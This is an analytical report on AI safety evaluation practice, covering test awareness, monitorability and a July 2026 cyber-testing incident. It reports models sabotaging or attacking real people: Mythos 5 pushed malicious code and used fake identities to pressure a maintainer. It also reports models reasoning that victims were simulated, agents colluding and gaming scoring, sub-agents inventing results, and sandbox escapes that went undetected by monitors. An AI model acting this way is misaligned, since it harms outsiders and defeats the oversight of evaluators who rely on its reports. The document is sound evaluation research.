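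The researchers also counted how often models said, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning. Mentioning a possible test doesn't mean a model firmly believed it was in one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

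### How much a clean result is still worth

Test awareness would weaken the evidence most if a model never sabotaged anything when it suspected a test, because only the runs in which it suspected nothing would then count. The table gives a rough calculation for this worst case. It starts from 297 runs without sabotage, assuming one run for each scenario in the second study, and uses the two awareness rates for models with written reasoning, plus a much higher rate that AISI has measured since.

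| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Runs that still provide evidence | Highest sabotage rate, when the model suspects nothing, that fits the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 297 | 1.0% |
| 17.1% | 246 | 1.2% |
| 36.3% | 189 | 1.6% |
| 96% | 12 | 22% |

Awareness hardly changes the conclusion at the rates in the first study, but at 96%, hundreds of runs provide about as much evidence as a dozen runs without awareness.

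The last rate comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The tests differed, so this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. But Anthropic's own figures have been rising too. The company found that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)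 objects that the company gave almost no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

The little evidence on that point is mixed. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor the system prompts, tools and code of real products. On their measure, the realism of audits for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models gamed the scoring about as often as before, so suspecting a test had probably not been holding them back much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a very different result for a newer model. Adding one line to a test to tell the model that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If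 it holds up, the worst case in the table reasonably describes at least one current model.

The newest models behave better in tests than Mythos 5 did, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be a much stronger reason to doubt good behaviour than to excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in AISI's own testing and found that models often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people they were harming were simulated. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advises evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

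### Less to read in the transcript

Both sabotage studies depended on reading what models wrote as they worked. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that such reading is becoming less informative. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

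One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in AISI's tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it out could also plan some sabotage that way. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

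AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while an AI monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The version of Mythos 5.2 it tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

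These results make the missing measurement more important for a sabotage study. The AI judge and the human reviewers found no sabotage in transcripts from 2025 and early 2026, when models still wrote out more of their reasoning. The same method could find none in a newer model's transcripts because the model wrote down less of its reasoning.

### What an auditor saves and what it can miss

An auditor removes most of the labour of running a test like this. Testing four models on 297 scenarios takes 1,188 runs, assuming one run for each pairing. If a person played the user and the tools, at an hour per run, that would take about 30 working weeks, and the person would have to write convincing program output on demand. Each of the two studies had five named authors. Because the tools are simulated, engineers also don't have to build a working copy of a company's systems, and the agent can't damage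 real servers.

Checking the results is slower but still manageable at this scale. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person could read all 1,188 in about ten weeks, and the five authors together could do it in about two. Transcripts of long programming sessions might well take longer to read.

Reading more transcripts won't reveal situations that the auditor never created. The auditor can only present the temptations it generates, and if the model under test is a close relative, both may overlook the same openings for sabotage. Souly and colleagues also noticed that the auditor retries from an earlier point when it detects signs that the other model suspects a test, so the final branch may contain no such signs, or only signs the auditor missed. They expected this effect to be minor with the models of the time, since the auditor made little effort to select such branches.

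The researchers also acknowledged that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping detection, or only in response to a trigger that no scenario contained. The studies covered only safety research, not other ways a model could cause harm, such as manipulating people's decisions. AISI plans to use a wider range of scenarios and try harder to provoke misbehaviour, without making the settings less realistic. The last two aims may conflict, because an auditor that tries harder to tempt a model tends to create dramatic situations that models recognise as tests.

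Anthropic has also worked on realism. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against evaluation awareness and 70 new scenarios, and a later add-on called Dish runs tests with a product's real instructions and software. These improvements save a small institute work, but they also mean that a company whose models are being tested helps decide how convincing the tests are and knows in detail how they are made.

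Two inexpensive checks would make the method more trustworthy. A team could write histories that contain sabotage, as Kirk and colleagues did for their continuation test, mix them into ordinary transcripts, and count how many its judge finds. It could also run some scenarios twice, with auditors from two rival companies. If a model behaved differently under the two, the team would know that its result depended on the auditor, and its researchers could read those runs first.

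## AI research assistants as evaluation staff

An auditor model runs a test that people have designed, while an AI research assistant can also work on the design, the code, the servers and the analysis of the results. AISI's staff already use such agents, including Claude Code. How much more an institute can hand over depends largely on how easily its staff can tell whether the work was done properly. Broken code usually crashes or fails a check, but a badly chosen evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

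### Searching AISI's own platform for faults

In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise on the institute's own research platform. Staff from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several unnamed frontier models to look for misconfigurations, which are settings that give a user or program more access than it should have.

The teams worked on a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data or users. An agent could therefore attack it without harming anyone, and any fault it found would also apply to the real platform. The teams assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access and wanted more permissions or other people's data or credentials. A misbehaving research assistant would start with much the same access.

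The teams tried three methods, each of which took more human effort to set up than the one before:

| Method | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Read AISI's private code and reported weaknesses | Sorted the reports afterwards |
| Automated probing | Attacked the staging platform alone, as an agent in Inspect | Built the test and checked the findings |
| Guided attack | Proposed actions and kept searching in parallel | Approved every action and pursued the best leads by hand |

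Several models found and exploited critical faults that AISI had not known about in its access controls, infrastructure settings and software supply chain. In the most striking case, an ordinary user could have reached other people's work and data in five steps. Automated probing and the guided attack both uncovered this route. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the faults.

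Source code review was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. It produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI. Others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code, which the model had not checked. AISI sometimes used a second model to filter the reports, but its engineers still had to compare the findings with the code and the running system.

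The other two methods probably did better because they produced their own evidence. An agent that reaches forbidden data has demonstrated a fault, whereas somebody still has to investigate any possible fault that a model reports from only reading the code. Staff had to spend time building the Inspect test first, but they had less to argue about afterwards.

£1,000 pays for about one day of a technical employee's time, by IFP's estimate of salaries, so the tokens were a tiny part of the cost of a two-week exercise involving three teams. AISI gave no total for staff hours. Its engineers might never have found the five-step route without the models, so part of the gain was better security rather than time saved.

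The exercise also tested whether AISI would notice an agent misusing its access. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. Agents can learn a lot without breaking in. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An institute that lets agents maintain its infrastructure has to assume they can learn at least as much.

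### More findings than people can check

A larger government exercise had the same difficulty with checking. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which nine government organisations, with help from AISI, used frontier models to search the government's public code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per weakness. Some were critical, but departments already knew about some of the 407 and had other protections in place.

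One team reduced false alarms by passing each repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member still checked every line and dealt with the remaining false alarms. The centre concluded that agents produce possible findings "far faster than humans can validate them".

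If an experienced engineer needed an hour to check each of the 407 findings, the checking would take about ten working weeks. At IFP's rate, that would cost roughly £53,000, about four times the token bill, not including repairs.

Both exercises suggest that, at least for this kind of work, an institute could protect its independence by choosing an assistant from a company whose model it isn't testing at the time, and probably lose little. All the models AISI tried found something worth fixing, and the centre found that how a team organised the search mattered more than which model it used.

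### Generating tests from a written description

Drafting a test of behaviour often means turning one idea into dozens of varied scenarios. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that does this. Bloom starts from a single behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when it makes decisions, and measures how often and how strongly that behaviour appears. Petri, the tool used in AISI's sabotage studies, explores a situation instead.

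The researcher writes a description of the behaviour and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages, starting with a model that spells out what would count as the behaviour and why it matters. Next, a model invents scenarios, each with a setting, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. In the last two stages, much as in a Petri run, an auditor holds the conversation and an AI judge scores it. Another model then writes an analysis of the whole set. Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so a developer can't simply train a model on the questions. Teams that want comparable results therefore need to share their configuration. Bloom can also export transcripts in Inspect's format.

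Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four kinds of behaviour and reported that the tests took a few days to conceive, refine and generate. Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand would take much longer.

In one of two validation tests, Anthropic's researchers instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, then checked whether Bloom could tell each altered model from the normal one. It could for every quirk except self-promotion, and when people read those transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is a reasonable check that Bloom detects obvious differences, but a model instructed to misbehave is much easier to catch than one that misbehaves rarely or tries to hide it.

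The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their marks with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as people did). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% range around 0.86 is about 0.75 to 0.93, so the order of the two judges is uncertain. Spearman correlation also compares only rankings, so a judge could mark every transcript too high and still score 1. That would be a serious fault if a government wanted to know how common a behaviour was.

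Neither check covers whether the behaviour was worth measuring, because a person had already chosen it. METR gave models the harder job of choosing what to measure, asking them to design new evaluations for its researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Although this account is second-hand, it is the most direct evidence about whether agents can replace the people who decide what to test, and for now they don't seem close to doing so.

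AISI has automated another kind of test-writing, in which success is much easier to confirm. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique for generating prompts that defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. A team can test directly whether a prompt gets past the safeguards, so it can generate large numbers of them without needing an expert to judge each one.

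### Longer tasks and what they are worth

Agents have improved fastest at work that software can check. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates its estimates of models' time horizons, meaning how long skilled people take to do the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would pass a working month of 160 hours around August 2027. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

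The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

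METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An engineer who has worked on an institute's sandboxes for years might finish the same task much faster, so handing it to an agent would save less time than the horizon suggests.

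A 50% success rate is also much more useful when software can check the work. If an agent has an even chance of repairing a broken test, three independent attempts would produce at least one good repair 87.5% of the time, and software could find it without anyone reading the failures. But software cannot judge which of ten possible tests would be most informative to a minister, so someone who could make that choice themselves has to read every attempt.

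METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Active human time is the right measure for a small team because it excludes the hours when an agent works alone. However, this was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical goal, and because both groups had AI help, it did not measure the gain over working without AI.

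### Two AI-written papers and their reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work with no numerical goal. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. One question, from researchers at AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was prepared for.

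Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for specialised chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference, on a scale of 1 to 6. The paper on personas scored 2 and the Toronto paper scored 1, both clear rejections. David Africa of AISI called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

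The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical problem for them, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early and then defended weak ones. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, then argued that no such detector could exist. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent.

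A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but it listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and usually responded by adding a caveat. AISI's engineers had a similar problem with the source code reviews, which identified real faults but rated too many of them as critical. METR (2026) saw the same problem in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

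Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. In a repeat of the Toronto question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same faults, though it overspent instead of underspending and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

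*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that did have a numerical target. Models had to invent an AI training method that improved results as much as a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, without having seen that invention. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may reflect that restriction more than the underlying model's ability. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

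The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents' finished papers hid or misrepresented experiments or data, but the papers did present weak negative results as substantial findings. In five cases, a sub-agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each one because its instructions required it to double-check. An institute should take the same precaution and should not treat an agent's summary of its own work as evidence.

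### What carries over to evaluation work

An agent that can't invent a training method may still be very useful to an evaluator. Rebuilding a published test in Inspect, repairing a sandbox or running the same questions on a new model requires no original discovery. The agents completed very similar engineering work unaided, so that finding should apply well to these tasks. Both papers scored only 2 out of 4 for significance, but that matters much less here because a government needs its measurements to be sound more than it needs them to be publishable.

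Some of the other criticisms should worry evaluators more. The AISI reviewers found that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied and had used a measure that might be circular. Those faults would be serious even in a routine test of dangerous behaviour.

Data analysis falls somewhere in between. One agent caught a statistical error that had briefly made its main finding appear reversed, and both supplied code to reproduce their results. But the Toronto agent concluded from a few failed attempts that nothing could work. An evaluator would make the same mistake by concluding that a model's safeguards were secure because six attacks had failed. Agents can therefore do much of the calculation, but people should decide what conclusion the numbers support.

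Agents may also be unreliable at improving an evaluator's tools. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. A team that let an agent tune its set-up this way might get lower scores without realising that the new set-up was the cause.

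The newest models still need supervision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's staff measure and analyse AI systems, so their work is much closer to an evaluator's than a typical office job is.

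In February 2026, AISI reported on a pilot with the government's Future of Work Unit that explored how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks. These tasks may resemble writing an institute's reports and briefings, but productivity gains on them are a poor guide to how much time an agent saves in building a simulated company network.

An institute could measure that saving directly from records it already has. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which METR has explored as a way to estimate time savings. AISI could apply the method to its staff's Claude Code logs. It would also need to record how long people spent correcting the agents' work, because many mistakes are found only after the transcript ends.

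### Where the work piles up

Writing and debugging code should speed up the most, followed by routine infrastructure work, generating variations on an existing test, and calculating results. Choosing what to test and checking what the agents produce will speed up least. The table gives an invented example for an evaluation that takes 100 person-days without agents. It assumes that agents make coding five times faster and data analysis three times faster, and that checking takes longer because people must also review the agents' code.

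| Part of the work | Days without agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code and infrastructure | 50 | 10 |
| Data analysis | 15 | 5 |
| Choosing and designing tests | 20 | 20 |
| Checking and interpreting | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

The team can do about 1.8 times as much, but design and checking now take 73% of its time instead of 35%. Fewer people can do these jobs than any others. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the real faults from the false alarms, and an engineer who didn't know the code could not have recognised a deliberate compromise. If only five people in a team of 30 can do this well, the team can use the agents' output only as fast as those five can check it, however many agents the other 25 run.

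Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, an evaluation team would need to work about twice as fast just to keep up with that one company.

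## The UK institute's July 2026 testing incident

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations for about three days before anyone at the institute noticed. Software ran the tests and kept complete logs, but AISI had not built any way to monitor the agents while they worked.

### From Saturday to Tuesday

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across seven models, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both settings were standard in its cyber testing at the time.

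In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A member of the public became suspicious and examined the code safely, and the maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance, which in the most serious case came from people outside AISI.

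The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. XenoSpectrum reports that the most serious run ended when Mythos 5 reached its token limit, which would mean the run ended before anyone intervened.

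AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to, because the agents used a connection the institute had given them. This makes the incident less alarming as evidence of models' ability to break containment, but it also means AISI bears more of the responsibility. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies".

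### Errors in the set-up

Some of the agents had an impossible task because, XenoSpectrum explains, their instructions put a network off limits that the intended solution required. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack the prohibited route. But agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions, so the fault can't explain every case. AISI hadn't told any of the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

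AISI had decided to allow internet access with earlier models, when it considered the risk acceptable, and it admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It had recent reasons to do so. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published its study of cheating, in which some agents had attacked systems that weren't their targets. Two days later, according to its list of posts, it published early lessons from stress-testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. AISI therefore knew that agents could go off target, and it knew a good deal about monitoring them. It also already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

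The open connection also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages, so the runs no longer had the same starting point. Counting them as independent attempts would make the results look more certain than they were.

### Who read the logs, and who checked the reading

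Over the following hours and days, AISI scanned the transcripts of all the runs automatically, and its experts then analysed them by hand. AISI also searched its archive for similar behaviour. The archive held about 40,000 older transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need more than six years to read them all, so without automated scanning AISI could only have checked a sample.

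Anthropic had to search far more. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its models had reached real systems during cyber tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic contacted them. In these tests the agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

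Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for more cases. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. This search found the three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

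Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have repeated Claude's reading of the transcripts, which would take one person well over a thousand years at 20 minutes each. Anthropic's researchers studied three of the incidents in depth. But for the millions of transcripts that Claude cleared, the main evidence of its reliability is that it found all four known cases. With only four cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 47% (at 95% confidence). These cases may also have been easier than average to find, because an earlier AI search had already found three of them.

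An ordinary spot check would add little at this scale. If people read 3,000 of the cleared transcripts at random and found nothing, as many as 9,200 incidents could still remain among the 9.2 million. Planting altered copies of the known incidents among the transcripts would reveal more, as would a second reading by a model from outside the Claude family.

A person or monitor reading a model's reasoning can end up sharing the model's mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. People had made much the same mistake in July, when Anthropic reported that its models apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite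 considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have based such strong claims on what the models wrote.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Outside investigators Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and published their findings on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

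At one hour of reading per agent, three people would have needed ten weeks. The findings came out about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the investigators probably relied on samples or software for much of the reading. However, they did not work for the company whose agents they were investigating, and they took responsibility for the conclusions under their own names.

### The October analysis of the model's behaviour

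AISI and Anthropic shared findings with each other, then published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) described its analysis as a study of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set.

Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. In a long run, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary so the model can keep working. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona", which carried a false assumption into the rest of the run. The researchers made that wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from there with simulated tools, so nothing reached the internet.

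Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered direct questions by saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An evaluator who had interviewed the model before the test would have been falsely reassured.

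The model often gave poor justifications. In some answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, though the year really was 2026. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task, but they couldn't confirm the cause without access to the training data.

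A second experiment used 100 invented scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. One of the eight models was Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic had released it without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main stated reason in runs where it did not.

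| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

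GPT-5.5's clean score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles. Opus 5.5's score also has a weakness, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra is hard to assess because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

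AI models also did most of the work in this study. Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the environment in every experiment and classified all the models' output, including its own. AISI's researchers analysed some transcripts by hand. Anthropic's parallel analysis also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, and the agreement between two methods makes that finding fairly solid. The small differences near the bottom of the table depend much more on whether Opus 5 classified every transcript correctly.

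### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made all three by 1 October and could restart most of its evaluation activity.

The first change was tighter control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Second, AISI introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Third, it reviewed how it designs tests and their environments, having promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

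This took several AISI teams about nine weeks, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If tools let a team do 2.1 times as much of this testing, as in the earlier worked example, stopping for nine weeks would lower the year's multiplier to about 1.7. This estimate doesn't count the time staff spent rebuilding the controls.

The outside review by METR is unfinished, and METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. In August AISI was still agreeing the review's scope with METR, and by the time of the October analysis it was sharing the transcripts and access METR needed. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to company staff as well as transcripts. Within a few months METR, a nonprofit, has become the main outside check on AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also uses AISI's Inspect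 to run its own tests, so it is less separate from the institute than a reviewer with its own tools would be.

### Too many runs, or the wrong settings?

One explanation is that automation let a small team start more tests than it could watch. Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. If AISI's 122 runs averaged 20 hours, watching them all would have taken one person about 2,440 hours, or 61 working weeks.

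A smaller test would probably have led to unsanctioned actions too. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If AISI had run it only ten times, the usual number of attempts per task, the chance of at least one such run would still have been about 90%, assuming that the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. Watching ten 20-hour runs would still take five working weeks. The length of the runs matters more than their number, since even one agent can keep working through a weekend.

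Team size doesn't explain much either. Anthropic has far more staff and computing power than AISI, but it took about three months to find its April incident and seven to find the one from January, while AISI noticed its own within three days.

The other explanation, an ordinary configuration error, better explains how the agents reached real people. AISI left open a connection that it restricted in its other tests, and it gave some agents a task with no permitted solution. A team working by hand could have made both mistakes, but automation made the first easier to repeat. A team that reuses a test set-up also reuses the judgements behind it, including any that were sound only for weaker models. Rechecking those judgements for each new model is part of the checking effort, r, and AISI had neglected it.

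Better monitoring would very likely have shortened the incident. People recognised the problem within minutes of looking, so it lasted three days almost entirely because nothing had prompted them to look sooner. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. The monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event failed. A live monitor should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions than to its explanations. It can still miss things, as happened in AISI's simulated sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2.

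Monitoring also needs people to respond to alarms. Suppose the 122 runs had taken place over four days, with 1,000 actions in each run, and a monitor had wrongly flagged one action in every thousand. It would have raised 122 false alarms, or about 30 a day. At ten minutes each, somebody would have spent about five hours a day on them, including Saturday and Sunday. If the monitor paused an agent until a person replied, an alarm at three in the morning would delay the test but wouldn't endanger anyone.

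A network that blocks every destination not on an approved list works without staff on duty at the weekend. It would have stopped most of the July actions regardless of how the agents interpreted their surroundings. But it also removes tools that a real attacker would have, so AISI has to decide for each test how much realism is worth the risk, and decide again when a stronger model arrives.

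## Relying on the companies under test

In July 2026, AISI chose to cut off internal access to its most capable models. A month earlier, Anthropic had switched off two of its models for all customers worldwide because of a US government order.

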